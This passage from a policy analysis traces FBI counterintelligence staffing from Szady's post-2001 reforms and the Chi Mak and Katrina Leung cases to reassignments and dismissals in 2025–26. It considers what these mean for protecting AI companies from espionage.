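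The case for adding a few agents is therefore stronger than the case for adding many. Stanford would benefit from an agent who knows the local research groups, answers when a worried student calls and can reach a machine learning specialist. Students would probably call less often if the agent had to fill a quota of interviews with Chinese students.

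## How the FBI rebuilt its counterintelligence programme after 2001

In 2002 the FBI began trying to staff every field office with agents who knew which local laboratories and companies foreign spies might target. David Szady, its new head of counterintelligence, also moved agents from criminal work, lengthened training and strengthened control from headquarters. This is the best documented attempt to expand counterintelligence capacity quickly, though the fullest account relies on the people who ran it. *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*, a December 2025 article in The Bulwark, a news site critical of President Trump, draws on interviews with Szady and his colleagues and on an internal FBI document from 2005. Audits from the time confirm parts of their story and reveal some weaknesses it leaves out.

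### The programme in the 1990s

Louis Freeh, a former agent and judge who became FBI director in 1993, wanted the bureau to concentrate on catching criminals. Within months he had sent most headquarters supervisors to work on street investigations. A field office can usually handle a bank robbery alone, but a spy case often involves several offices, large surveillance teams and other agencies, and few people were left in Washington to coordinate them. During an investigation into the suspected theft of nuclear warhead designs, supervisors in Albuquerque pulled agents away to chase gangs and fugitives, and leads went cold.

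Freeh was only partly to blame. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006) found that in the early 1980s headquarters had given field offices much of its authority over counterintelligence against China. A 1995 headquarters report praised the results and noted that managers had instructions to take a "hands off" approach and agree to what field offices wanted unless they had a specific reason to refuse.

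Counterintelligence also had little prestige. Frank Montoya, a retired agent, told The Bulwark that some offices treated it as "the rubber gun squad", a place for people they couldn't use anywhere else. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, says the FBI judged performance mainly by arrests and convictions, which made long intelligence investigations that might produce neither "not career-enhancing". Meanwhile Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor, spied for Moscow from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007).

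### What Szady changed

Robert Mueller, who succeeded Freeh a week before the September 2001 attacks, at first told Szady that counterintelligence was about "espionage, espionage, espionage". Szady took this to mean that Mueller wanted prosecutions he could show to Congress. Szady preferred to stop thefts before they happened, which rarely produces an arrest.

In April 2002 Szady invited six influential field office heads to Washington to hear his plan. One of them, Charlie Mathews, was known for his contempt for counterintelligence. Mathews asked Szady why he wasn't demanding more people from Mueller if the threat was as bad as he said. Szady then asked for 225 agents from the criminal side.

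Public figures fall slightly short of that number. Walker, the head of Congress's audit office, testified in June 2003 that the FBI had permanently moved 674 field positions from drugs, white-collar crime and violent crime to counterterrorism and counterintelligence combined (*FBI Reorganization*, 2003). The FBI's planning figures assigned 480 field agents to counterterrorism (FBI, 2002), and the bureau confirmed that number to the 9/11 Commission in 2004. That leaves at most 194 for counterintelligence. Szady's team may have remembered how many agents it requested rather than how many it received, or the bureau may have made up the difference with new positions that Congress funded. Either way, the increase averaged about four agents for each of the 56 field offices.

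Those agents did not necessarily work on counterintelligence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004) used time records to find out what agents had worked on. In the 2003 fiscal year, terrorism-related work occupied 845 more agents than the FBI had planned. Two types of counterintelligence case were among the 30 kinds of investigation that had lost the most agents since 2000, although the FBI was opening many more counterintelligence cases of some other types. The published version omits the counterintelligence figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the total effort rose. GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004) shows that the share of field agent positions in national security work rose from 25 to 36 per cent in two years, but it counts counterintelligence together with terrorism and cybercrime.

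The evidence for the new squads is better. In *Focus on Counterintelligence*, a 2004 interview on the FBI's website, Szady said that every field office had at least one dedicated counterintelligence squad and that CIA and military staff served on squads around the country. This is still only Szady's account, but he gave it publicly at the time, when any field office could have contradicted him.

According to The Bulwark, counterintelligence training at the FBI's academy in Quantico, Virginia, grew from three hours to three weeks. David Szady told senators in April 2002 that the FBI had never had a systematic programme to train agents in counterintelligence throughout their careers (*Testimony of Mr. David Szady*, 2002).

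Field offices also gained a deputy head for national security, so specialists could be promoted without going back to criminal work. This was slow to change who led the offices. In 2005, *Intelligence at Home*, a chapter in the presidential WMD Commission's report on intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons, reported that only nine of the 56 field office heads came from outside the Criminal Division. It also described field offices that were still tempted to put ordinary crime first.

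Szady used existing staff to create a Counterespionage Section at headquarters, which managed all major spy cases and decided which deserved the most people. Its first head, Michael Rochford, recalls that it handled nearly 800 "hot cases" at any one time.

Support for agents was the weakest part of the expansion. Walker's auditors questioned 176 agents and 34 analysts in 14 field offices. Seventy per cent of the agents said their office had too few intelligence analysts, and 53 per cent said it had too little computer and technical support. FBI managers had chosen the respondents, so the percentages may not hold for the whole bureau. But managers and agents also told the auditors that they lacked people who could seize and examine computer evidence, a basic need when investigating any modern theft of technology.

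The FBI fell well short of its 2004 target for new analysts and had not worked out how many it needed, according to Government Executive's *FBI falls short in hiring, retaining intelligence analysts* (2005). Analysts complained of low pay, poor prospects and a lack of respect. The WMD Commission found one office using analysts to load telephone numbers into a database. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported a backlog of unreviewed foreign-language counterintelligence recordings. The FBI's budget grew by 68 per cent between the 2000 and 2005 fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), so lack of money was not the obvious cause of these problems.

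### Know your domain

The slogan for the new strategy came from a planning session at Quantico, where an agent said, "You have to know your damn domain." Szady shortened it to "know your domain". Each field office was to find out which companies, research centres, military bases, nuclear laboratories and universities in its area a foreign intelligence service might target. Agents would then get to know people there and ask them to report suspicious purchases or unusual interest in their work. They would also recruit informants near suspected front companies.

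One gap was in northern Idaho, where Navy engineers test submarine designs in a deep lake. Tom Mahlik, a Navy investigator who later worked with the FBI, told The Bulwark that the bureau's regional office in Salt Lake City had not known the site existed, though Chinese spies had. Agents later warned the researchers there that a bartender or ski instructor who asked them questions might be gathering intelligence.

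Montoya took the method to Milwaukee, where his supervisor doubted that Wisconsin had any spies. He worked with a company in Wausau that sold carbon-fibre tubing abroad, so that it would notice suspicious orders. He also helped catch Wen Ning, a former Chinese consulate employee and FBI informant who was sending China computer chips for missiles. Wen received a five-year prison sentence.

Starting with the likely targets is much better than trying to watch every visitor from a hostile country, which would be illegal and impossible. But the reformers did not always follow this approach. Szady said a field office should be able to answer questions such as "What are all the Chinese nationals doing in North Dakota?" The FBI also cultivated contacts in Chinese student associations. An agent who begins with that question or those contacts is investigating people because of where they come from,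 which many scientists accused the bureau of doing in the later university cases.

Universities were already wary of the FBI in 2002 because they remembered COINTELPRO, its secret campaign against civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War, and the more recent prosecution of Wen Ho Lee. Company executives worried that visits from the FBI would unsettle investors. Szady's team spent years trying to win both groups over. Nobody can count the thefts this outreach prevented, so the best evidence for the strategy is a handful of cases like Montoya's, described mostly by the agents who worked on them.

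### The Chi Mak investigation

The reformers' favourite success began in 2003, when another intelligence agency told the FBI that someone at a defence contractor in southern California was leaking Navy technology to China. According to The New York Sun's *FBI Frets in Spy Case Over China*, the tip originally came from someone in China's security apparatus. The suspect was Chi Mak, an engineer at Power Paragon who worked on ship propulsion.

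James Gaylord, the lead agent, did not want the case at first, because Chinese espionage investigations had a reputation for ending careers. He and his partner from the Navy's investigative service asked headquarters for help and quickly received nearly two dozen agents, six surveillance teams and several analysts, which was more than they had requested. When managers in Los Angeles tried to take people back for other work, the Counterespionage Section sometimes helped Gaylord's supervisor overrule them.

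In June 2004, while Mak and his wife were on a cruise to Alaska, agents secretly searched their house. According to an agent's affidavit cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Probe Lasted a Year*, they later hid a camera to watch the couple's computer and intercepted Mak's email. They also mounted cameras on light poles across the street and in the car park at his work. On 28 October 2005 agents arrested Mak and his wife at home, and his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport as they prepared to fly to China with an encrypted disk.

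A jury convicted Mak in May 2007, roughly four years after the tip. In March 2008 a judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison, the Department of Justice announced.

No field office could have supplied a team of that size from its share of Szady's 225 new agents, because Mak's case used the equivalent of about a tenth of them. Staffing each of Rochford's 800 cases at the same level would have taken some 19,000 agents, and the whole FBI had little more than 12,000. The Counterespionage Section was valuable largely because it could choose a few cases and keep agents assigned to them.

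The result was also less clear-cut than the reformers suggest. Agents found classified documents in the house, according to The Bulwark. But the jury convicted Mak of conspiring to export unclassified but export-controlled data, and of failing to register as a Chinese agent, The Washington Times (2007) reported. Government leaks had promoted it as a major espionage case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese 'spy' case goes to the jury*. Mak's lawyer said that engineers had discussed some of the material at an international conference, the Los Angeles Times' *Sentence issued in military data case* reported. The lawyer also mocked prosecutors for failing to prove more serious charges after 18 months of intense surveillance, according to OC Weekly's *The Boring Identity*.

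The Bulwark also miscounts the defendants. It says that agents arrested Mak and five relatives in October 2005. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors charged four relatives, and agents arrested one of them seven months after Mak. All four pleaded guilty. The error is small, but it is a reason to check the reformers' other numbers.

Even so, the Mak investigation led the FBI to Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a Boeing engineer who had spied for China for about 30 years, according to ClearanceJobs' *This Day in History* (2021). Because the tip came while Mak was still active, agents could gather evidence of his dealings with China as they happened, which they were never able to do with Linwei Ding.

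### Katrina Leung

In April 2003, a year into Szady's reforms, the FBI arrested Katrina Leung, one of its best-paid informants on China. Leung, a prominent figure in Los Angeles's Chinese community, had received more than $1.7 million from the bureau over 18 years. Her handler, James J. Smith, had begun an affair with her in 1983. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that Leung obtained classified information through Smith and passed some of it to China without permission. Leung denies spying for China.

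FBI officials received repeated warnings about Leung. In 1990 they learned that she had told Chinese officials about a secret technical operation. The next year they discovered that she was using an alias to speak to a Chinese intelligence handler and giving away details of FBI investigations. Headquarters left Smith to deal with it. In 1992 a source said that China had a double agent called Katrina "working in the FBI". Headquarters did not know that the source had named Leung, and it sent Smith to question him. A few years later an analyst noticed that Leung had not taken a lie detector test for a decade and drafted an order for one. A headquarters supervisor thought the wording was too strong and changed the order to a suggestion, which Smith ignored.

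In spring 2000 another report said that Leung had a source inside the FBI. A section chief at headquarters promptly told Smith about it. The bureau did not begin investigating Leung until May 2001, after Smith had retired.

Staff shortages played a part. Agents and managers told the inspector general that the China programme had too few people and too much work, and supervisors said they had no time to read all of Leung's reports. But somebody noticed the problem on each occasion, and managers then trusted Smith to resolve it because he knew more about China than they did. Extra agents on his squad might have made matters worse. A colleague, Steve Conley, told The Bulwark that agents there had instructions to run their work past both Smith and Leung.

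Both criminal cases ended in convictions for lesser offences. Smith pleaded guilty to making false statements and received probation. A judge dismissed the main charges against Leung because prosecutors had restricted her lawyers' access to Smith. She later admitted lying to the FBI and filing a false tax return.

The bureau responded with a new system for vetting counterintelligence sources, which the WMD Commission praised in 2005 as "sophisticated and intensive". It was much slower to follow through on the inspector general's 11 recommendations. In 2010 the FBI told the inspector general that there was no limit on how many years an agent could handle the same source. By October 2013 it had fully carried out only five of the recommendations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2013).

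### The debate over a separate service

Leung's arrest helped those who wanted to take domestic intelligence away from the FBI. In the summer of 2003 six authors, including Freeh's former deputy Robert Bryant, argued in The Economist for a new domestic intelligence service. Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, floated proposals for an American version of MI5, the British security service, which cannot arrest people. Michelle Van Cleave, who had just taken over the office that coordinated counterintelligence across government, wanted authority over the FBI's part of it.

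The critics' best argument was that a police force will always favour work that leads to arrests. Szady and Mueller replied that arrest and search powers were useful against spies, and that agents who had to justify their work in court were more likely to respect civil rights. John Pistole, a former deputy director, recalls that some MI5 officials wished their service and the police were a single organisation.

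The 9/11 Commission rejected a separate agency in 2004 and recommended a specialised national security workforce inside the FBI, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report* recounts. The WMD Commission agreed the following year and proposed a National Security Service within the bureau, combining counterterrorism, counterintelligence and the intelligence directorate. The White House approved the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform Implementation at the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2005) set out the option of a stand-alone agency, but Congress did not create one.

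The WMD Commission called American counterintelligence as a whole "fractured, myopic, and marginally effective", and advised policymakers to reconsider an MI5-style agency if the FBI failed to reform. It also feared that field offices would reassign national security staff to more urgent police work, and wanted any reassignment to be temporary and to require the new service's permission. Former agents now say that counterintelligence specialists have regularly been working on immigration cases, which makes that fear look reasonable.

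Van Cleave's alternative has not worked well either. She concludes in *U.S. Counterintelligence* (2023) that the national office failed to achieve its main goals, mostly because nobody agreed on what they were. A new agency could have run into the same disagreement while also losing the FBI's experienced agents.

### What would work for AI companies

"Know your domain" would be the easiest practice to apply to AI research, since it needs only a few agents who know the companies and whose staff trust them enough to call. The agents would need to update their list of companies often and follow what Chinese investors and incubators publish, such as the summary of Ding's pitch in Beijing.

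A squad in every field office makes less sense for AI, because so many of the leading companies are around San Francisco. A few agents elsewhere could keep in touch with universities and data centres. The Counterespionage Section is a better model, because machine learning specialists will be too scarce to place in 56 offices. A central team could send them wherever they were needed and stop local managers from reassigning them.

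Szady's method of expansion would not produce those specialists. He could expand the programme quickly because agents from drug squads already knew how to interview witnesses, run surveillance and obtain warrants. Three weeks at Quantico could teach them the basics of how a foreign service recruits, but not how to judge whether a stolen training log is valuable. In the Mak case, Gaylord had a partner from the Navy, which was going to use the technology and knew what was sensitive. When the stolen work belongs to a private AI company, the government often has nobody comparable to ask.

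Any machine learning specialists the FBI hires will need colleagues who can check their work. Smith's managers deferred to him because he was the China expert, and an agent with no background in machine learning would be just as likely to defer to the only specialist in the office. The bureau would do better to hire at least two specialists for the central team and have one review the other's conclusions before a case goes to prosecutors.

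## American counterintelligence staffing since 2025

David Szady's reforms gave every FBI field office at least one counterintelligence squad. In October 2026 NPR, citing five people familiar with the FBI, reported that in many of the 56 offices those squads had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled. The bureau said the report was false. Outsiders cannot check because the size of each squad is secret, but they can examine the FBI's budget, three counts of the staff it lent to immigration enforcement, and the departures of experienced people. This evidence points to a substantial loss of capacity since January 2025, and most of it came from how the administration used and dismissed staff, not from cuts to funded posts.

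### Funded posts

In its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, the FBI (2026) asked Congress to pay for 37,702 posts: 14,190 special agents, 3,016 intelligence analysts and 20,496 other professional staff. It gave no total for counterintelligence alone. The request combines counterintelligence with counterterrorism in one budget unit, which also covers part of the FBI's work against hackers, some surveillance and hostage rescue teams, some overseas offices and a share of administration.

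Congress funded 13,252 posts in this unit for 2025 and 12,996 for 2026, a fall of about 2 per cent. That is far too small to leave squads half empty. If NPR's sources are right, the FBI has either left funded posts unfilled or assigned the people elsewhere.

The budget also gives the amount of work the FBI expects from those posts, measured in full-time years. For 2026, the FBI expected 12,125 years of work from the 12,996 posts, or 93 per cent of what a fully staffed unit would provide. This appears to contradict NPR's sources, but it is a planning estimate for a very large unit, in which counterintelligence squads could be empty while counterterrorism squads are full. It also does not record what anybody worked on.

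Elsewhere in the request, the FBI sought $15 million for recruitment, retention and relocation payments, partly to address "persistent staffing gaps", and said it was having more trouble hiring and keeping qualified people. It also said its instructors were too busy with basic training to develop or teach advanced courses on complex threats. None of this proves that counterintelligence squads are half empty, but it makes the bureau's flat denial harder to accept as a full answer.

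For 2027 the FBI asked for 154 more counterintelligence posts, 90 of them for agents, at a cost of $73.2 million. It described their duties only in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether any would involve AI. Spread evenly, the 90 agents would give each field office fewer than two, whereas Szady's expansion added about four per office. The FBI expected the new posts to provide only 79 years of work in the first year, presumably because it would fill them gradually. Its request for fighting violent crime was more than four times as large, in both posts and money.

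### Agents lent to immigration enforcement

Before 2025, few FBI agents worked on finding and deporting people who are in the country illegally, which is the job of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). President Trump's deportation campaign needed far more officers than ICE had, so the administration borrowed them from other agencies. There are three different counts of the FBI's contribution.

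Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained from the FBI one count of its agents assigned to immigration enforcement, according to the Daily Herald's *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from October 2025. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published another count, which The Marshall Project (2025) dates to late August. FEDagent's *15,000 Federal Law Enforcement Agents Diverted for Immigration Efforts* reports that Cato's source had received it from someone inside ICE's deportation branch. The largest number comes from records that the FBI released under the Freedom of Information Act, described in The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants*.

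| Count | Reported by | People covered | What qualified | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's FBI data | Daily Herald | About 13,000 agents | At least half of working time | Early autumn 2025 | About 3,000 (23 per cent) |
| ICE's count | FEDagent | 13,700 agents | Helping ICE's deportation branch | Late August 2025 | 2,840 (21 per cent) |
| FBI records | The Intercept | 38,000 employees | Immigration-related work, apparently as little as an hour a day | 20 January to 7 September 2025, cumulative | 9,161 (24 per cent) |

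Between a fifth and a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration in late summer and early autumn 2025. Warner's figure and ICE's agree well, considering that they come from different agencies and were a few weeks apart.

The 9,161 is a cumulative count of everyone who worked on immigration at any point in nearly eight months, however briefly. The number working on it at any one time was smaller. It was 279 before the inauguration, 1,390 six days afterwards, 2,941 in February, more than 5,700 in May and more than 6,500, or about 17 per cent of the workforce, in September. The records do not separate agents from other employees. The cumulative total also comes to roughly a quarter, but only by coincidence.

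People have confused counts of FBI personnel with counts of FBI agents. A report by the American Civil Liberties Union put the FBI's contribution at 9,161 personnel, "or at least one in five FBI special agents", according to Axios' *Trump's deportation push is rewiring U.S. policing, ACLU report says* (2026). If all 9,161 were agents, they would be two-thirds of the FBI's agents rather than one in five.

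Warner's data are the most useful for judging capacity because they count agents who spent at least half their time on immigration. If each of the 3,000 agents spent exactly half, the FBI lost the work of 1,500 agents, or about 12 per cent of the total. If they spent all their time on it, the loss was 23 per cent. The true loss is probably between these figures, plus the time other agents spent on immigration.

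Warner's data list counterintelligence among the duties that lost agents, along with cybercrime, terrorism and drug trafficking, but the published figures do not show how many each lost. In the largest field offices, more than 40 per cent of agents were on immigration work. The figures do not name those offices, so it is unclear whether San Francisco, which covers most of the leading AI companies, was among them.

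A letter from the office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, cites former agents who said that counterintelligence specialists were taking turns on immigration cases. According to the reporting the letter relied on, this had limited investigations of unregistered foreign agents. Rotation interrupts work that depends on continuity, such as regular meetings with an informant or round-the-clock surveillance, even though a squad's strength stays the same on paper. One former prosecutor described such an interruption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. national security offices, weakened by firings, confront Mideast war* (2026). More than half a dozen agents had been following a man who officials feared was planning a violent attack. FBI Director Kash Patel moved them to immigration work, which left the bureau less able to keep watching the man.

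Street crime was a distraction as well as immigration. From August 2025 the FBI sent more than 100 agents a night to fight it in Washington, and hundreds of agents from its Washington field office worked overnight shifts several times a week. An unnamed former senior official told Government Executive, for *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025), that an acquaintance had tried to contact the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and was told that the whole office was out patrolling the streets. The story is second-hand, but an AI company's security team might one day need to contact the FBI for the same reason.

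### Who went back

Some of the borrowed agents returned to national security work in the summer of 2025. *FBI plans to shift agents from immigration enforcement to counterterrorism* (Faulders, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reported that after the United States bombed Iran that June, the FBI discussed moving at least a couple of thousand agents from immigration to counterterrorism and cyber threats. The Intercept says the bureau did move some agents back to counterterrorism, but gives no number.

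The relief was either temporary or offset by new reassignments. More FBI staff were working on immigration in September than in May, and Warner's data still showed about 3,000 agents in the autumn. The extra $170 billion that Congress gave immigration and border agencies in July had not reduced ICE's need for borrowed agents by September. There was also no announcement that agents had returned to counterintelligence in particular.

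No newer count has appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer was still using the October 2025 figure in March 2026, so any claim that a quarter of FBI agents work on immigration today relies on data more than a year old.

### Dismissals at the FBI

In late February 2026 Patel fired about a dozen agents and staff from CI-12, a counterintelligence squad in Washington that investigated foreign spies and the mishandling of classified documents. Rabinowitz reports in *Kash Patel gutted FBI counterintelligence team tasked with tracking Iranian threats* that all of them had worked on the investigation into classified documents that Trump kept at his Florida estate after his first term. The squad had also tracked possible Iranian revenge attacks after an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani in 2020. The United States went to war with Iran days after the dismissals.

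FBI spokesman Ben Williamson said the people Patel had dismissed "acted unethically and violated the mission" and that three of them were experts on Iran. The bureau would not say what they had done wrong.

The FBI could fill the dozen posts, a tiny fraction of its workforce, within months, but it would have more difficulty replacing the informants. Current and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that each of the Iran experts probably had sources in Iranian American communities, and that such relationships usually end when the agent leaves because they depend on personal trust. Similarly, the security chief at an AI company may know a particular agent well enough to call about a vague suspicion, and that relationship would also usually end when the agent left.

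The FBI has lost more senior people too. Robert Wells, who oversaw all of its national security work, was forced out at the start of Trump's second term. Michael Feinberg, one of the bureau's leading experts on Chinese espionage, left under pressure in the summer of 2025 because he was friends with a former agent on Patel's published list of enemies. A former Justice Department employee told NOTUS (*Inside the 'Brain Drain' of Counterintelligence Prosecutors at DOJ*) that many experienced agents were taking early retirement and that rebuilding their knowledge of foreign services' methods would take decades. "Decades" may be an exaggeration, since Szady's team made visible progress in a few years. But Szady had veteran spy hunters to build around, and many of their successors are now leaving.

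### The loss of prosecutors

The Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, whose division must approve any charge of economic espionage, shrank from 40 lawyers to 27 by August 2025. NOTUS reported that the department fired at least three prosecutors because they had worked on criminal cases against Trump, that several left when managers refused to let them work remotely, and that about half a dozen more left because they feared retaliation or layoffs.

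The section also had three chiefs in just over three weeks. Jennifer Gellie left on 18 July. Her successor, Scott Bradford, was nominated as Oregon's chief federal prosecutor the following week, and Scott Lara took over in August. Lara had worked on 155 federal cases, none with national security charges, and for his first few days he lacked the clearance to enter his own section's secure offices. Sources told NOTUS that a growing backlog of espionage cases from around the country was waiting for the section's approval.

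The Justice Department called these claims "uninformed allegations". It said the section worked swiftly with prosecutors across the country and that the National Security Division had more than 220 lawyers. That number covers the whole division, including its counterterrorism staff, so it does not show the section's own staffing level.

By March 2026 many of the division's offices had lost at least half of their employees, people familiar with the matter told Rabinowitz. The department also assigned some national security prosecutors and FBI agents to redact the Jeffrey Epstein files before their release, which left the remaining lawyers with less time. No one has published a newer figure for the counterintelligence section, so the most reliable estimate of its loss is still about a third.

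The shortage matters to AI companies even if the remaining lawyers are good, because these cases take an unusual amount of preparation. Lawyers have to persuade intelligence agencies to release evidence, work out what a court may see, and decide early what would prove a link to a foreign government. The espionage charges against Linwei Ding failed on the question of that link. A section with a third fewer lawyers and a new chief is more likely to bring such cases too early or to delay them.

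### Cuts to the coordinating offices

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence shrank from about 2,000 staff in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026. It kept shrinking that summer, losing about 200 people between 1 June and late July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. More of them were intelligence officers returning to the CIA and other home agencies than people who had been fired, so the government as a whole lost fewer skilled staff than the office did.

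Less is known about the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Government Executive reported that by September 2025 it had gone from five directors to one, and that officials expected severe budget cuts. The Senate had confirmed a new head, George Wesley Street, and the administration cannot formally close the centre without Congress, but former officials feared that the centre would survive in name only.

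The centre combines reports from many agencies to identify campaigns that no single agency can see, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers in important industries. Officials also told Government Executive that friendly foreign services were sharing less intelligence with the United States, largely because they no longer knew whom to call.

Some former intelligence officials agree with Trump that the director's office had grown far beyond what Congress intended, and Van Cleave says the national counterintelligence office had failed in its main aims. A bill in Congress would change who leads counterintelligence, but shrinking the current coordinating office, however weak it is, does not assign its work to anyone else.

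### The FBI leadership's case

Patel's supporters reasonably argue that the FBI kept too many agents in Washington. The bureau plans to move about 1,500 of them out of the capital, according to Marcus in *'Patel needs to wake up'*. Some former officials support the idea because field squads do most of the investigating. An agent in San Francisco, unlike a supervisor at headquarters, can visit an AI company the same afternoon it calls. If even a tenth of the 1,500 joined counterintelligence squads, they would add about 150 agents, compared with the 90 in the budget request.

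The bureau has not said how many will do so, and its first stated priority is violent crime. Other former senior agents told Marcus that the more decentralised structure and the emphasis on immigration would leave the country more exposed to espionage. A similar move in the 1990s supports their view, since it left too few people in Washington to coordinate spy cases.

The leadership also defends the reassignments. An FBI spokesperson told The Intercept that the bureau constantly reviews its needs and will "surge resources" to meet them. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told senators in October 2025 that agents working with Homeland Security were removing people who had committed violent crimes. The Washington field office said its national security work had not slowed during the night patrols.

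The main evidence that the FBI's counterintelligence operation remains strong is the number of arrests. Williamson said that the FBI had a "robust counterintelligence operation, with personnel all over the country", and that counterintelligence arrests rose by 35 per cent in 2025. In July 2026 the bureau announced a rise of 53 per cent. Rabinowitz, whose sources were mostly critics, acknowledges that the FBI and the Justice Department brought many national security cases in the year after Trump returned to office, including some over stolen trade secrets.

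The Washington Examiner's *It's now or never to reform US counterintelligence* argues instead that the FBI's weakness is its organisation, rather than its people or priorities, because it has too many missions. The article also criticises Patel for his lack of national security experience. Its argument suggests that returning every agent to a counterintelligence squad would not stop the bureau from reassigning them again.

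### Why former officials distrust arrest counts

According to The Bulwark, Szady's programme tried to block or trap foreign agents early. As a result, much of its work produced no arrests. If an FBI agent warns an engineer about a suspicious new friend and the engineer stops answering her messages, the FBI has prevented a theft, but its annual arrest total does not increase. Veterans of the programme therefore regard arrests as a by-product of counterintelligence, and sometimes as a sign that prevention failed.

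Counting arrests can also distort the work, because a squad under pressure for results may arrest a foreign intelligence officer's least important contact early instead of continuing to watch the officer. Arrests could then rise for a while even as the agency's knowledge of foreign services declined. There is no direct evidence that the FBI has done this, but an arrest total cannot rule it out.

According to the FBI's budget request, the bureau's counterintelligence powers cover espionage, the mishandling of sensitive information, theft of intellectual property, and breaches of export and trade restrictions. The 35 per cent rise in arrests could therefore come largely from people smuggling goods to countries under sanctions. The bureau did not give the number of arrests or a breakdown by type of case.

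Arrests and convictions also reflect decisions officials made years earlier. When NOTUS asked the Justice Department about its departing prosecutors, the department pointed to the recent conviction of a Navy sailor who had spied for China and the sentencing of a man who had sent weapons to North Korea. Prosecutors had filed both cases under President Biden.

### How long a case lasts

Figures from July 2020 allow an estimate of that delay. Christopher Wray, then the director of the FBI, said that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every 10 hours, which is about 876 a year. He also said that the FBI had nearly 5,000 counterintelligence cases open and that almost half of them, or almost 2,500, concerned China.

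If cases close as fast as they open, the number of open cases stays the same, and a simple rule connects the figures:

open cases = new cases per year × average length of a case in years

Dividing 2,500 by 876 gives an average of about 2.8 years, which is probably a little low. For years the FBI had been opening more cases involving China than it closed, so many of the open cases were still recent.

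An arrest normally comes before a case closes, so the average time to an arrest is less than 2.8 years, and some cases move very fast. Even so, many of the 2025 arrests must have come from investigations that began in 2023 or earlier, before Patel ran the FBI. Losing agents in 2025 might not noticeably reduce arrests until 2027 or 2028.

### What a shortage does to the backlog

The same figures can be used to estimate how open cases would build up during a staff shortage. Suppose the FBI starts with 2,500 open China cases, still opens 876 a year, and closes fewer in proportion to the staff time it loses. The table shows the results, rounded to the nearest ten, for the low and high estimates from Warner's data and for a squad with 55 per cent of its normal staff, the middle of the range NPR reported.

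| Staff time lost | Cases closed per year | Open after one year | Open after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 880 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 12 per cent | 770 | 2,610 | 2,710 |
| 23 per cent | 670 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| 45 per cent | 480 | 2,890 | 3,290 |

In the worst case, the backlog grows by almost a third in two years. Each agent's caseload grows much faster, because fewer agents share more cases. After one year at 55 per cent staffing, each remaining agent would have more than twice as many cases as before.

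The backlog would also outlast the shortage. If the FBI returned to full strength after two years, it would again close as many cases a year as it opened, 876, so the extra 790 or so would remain open. With 10 per cent more staff than before the shortage, it would need about nine years to clear them.

These numbers illustrate the problem and are not a forecast. Nobody has published how many China cases the FBI opens now, and the true rate could be much higher or lower than in 2020. Squads are rarely full, so a squad with 55 per cent of its posts filled has probably lost less than 45 per cent of its normal staff. If squads normally fill 90 per cent of their posts, the loss would be about 39 per cent. The calculation also treats all cases and all agents as equal. Remaining staff could limit the damage by concentrating on the cases that take the least time, but losing the most experienced agents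 would make it worse. The three rows of losses should not be added together, because an agent on loan might count as either a vacancy or a filled post.

The least realistic assumption is that the FBI keeps opening cases at a constant rate. A supervisor with half a squad would likely close weak cases early and open fewer new ones rather than let cases pile up for years. At 55 per cent staffing, the FBI could keep the number of open China cases at 2,500 by turning away about 390 potential cases a year. Congress would see a stable caseload, and arrests from older investigations could keep rising.

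Many of the rejected leads would have come to nothing, but thefts of AI research can look unimportant at first, especially to someone who cannot judge what a file is worth. Ding's theft initially looked unimportant even to Google's own investigator.

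## Counterintelligence offices inside the US national laboratories

The Department of Energy bases counterintelligence officers at its national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and do much of the government's research in physics and computing. Because these officers work alongside the people involved, they may see the importance of a lead that an FBI squad would overlook. The system took shape in the late 1990s, while the FBI was mishandling an investigation into lost warhead secrets. The agents on that case had too little time for it and were wrong about what China had taken.

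### Kindred Spirit

The Bulwark reports that in 1995 a source gave the CIA Chinese documents that seemed to describe a weapon very similar to the W88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead. The Energy Department codenamed its inquiry Kindred Spirit and asked a group of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to work out what China had learned.

In a two-page summary finished in September 1995, the group concluded that China had obtained some classified information, which had helped Chinese scientists avoid unproductive lines of research, but might have made its advance independently. The FBI never received the summary. Officials from the department's intelligence office briefed the FBI without any of the weapons designers present, and described a larger loss than the group had found. As a result, the FBI spent years "investigating the wrong crime", according to *The Predicate*, a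 chapter of a Department of Justice review led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows.

The FBI could have discovered the error. It had declined an invitation to follow the group's work, and in August 1995 its own agent at Los Alamos reported that the experts disagreed. The government had qualified specialists who gave a careful answer, but the investigators never discussed it with them.

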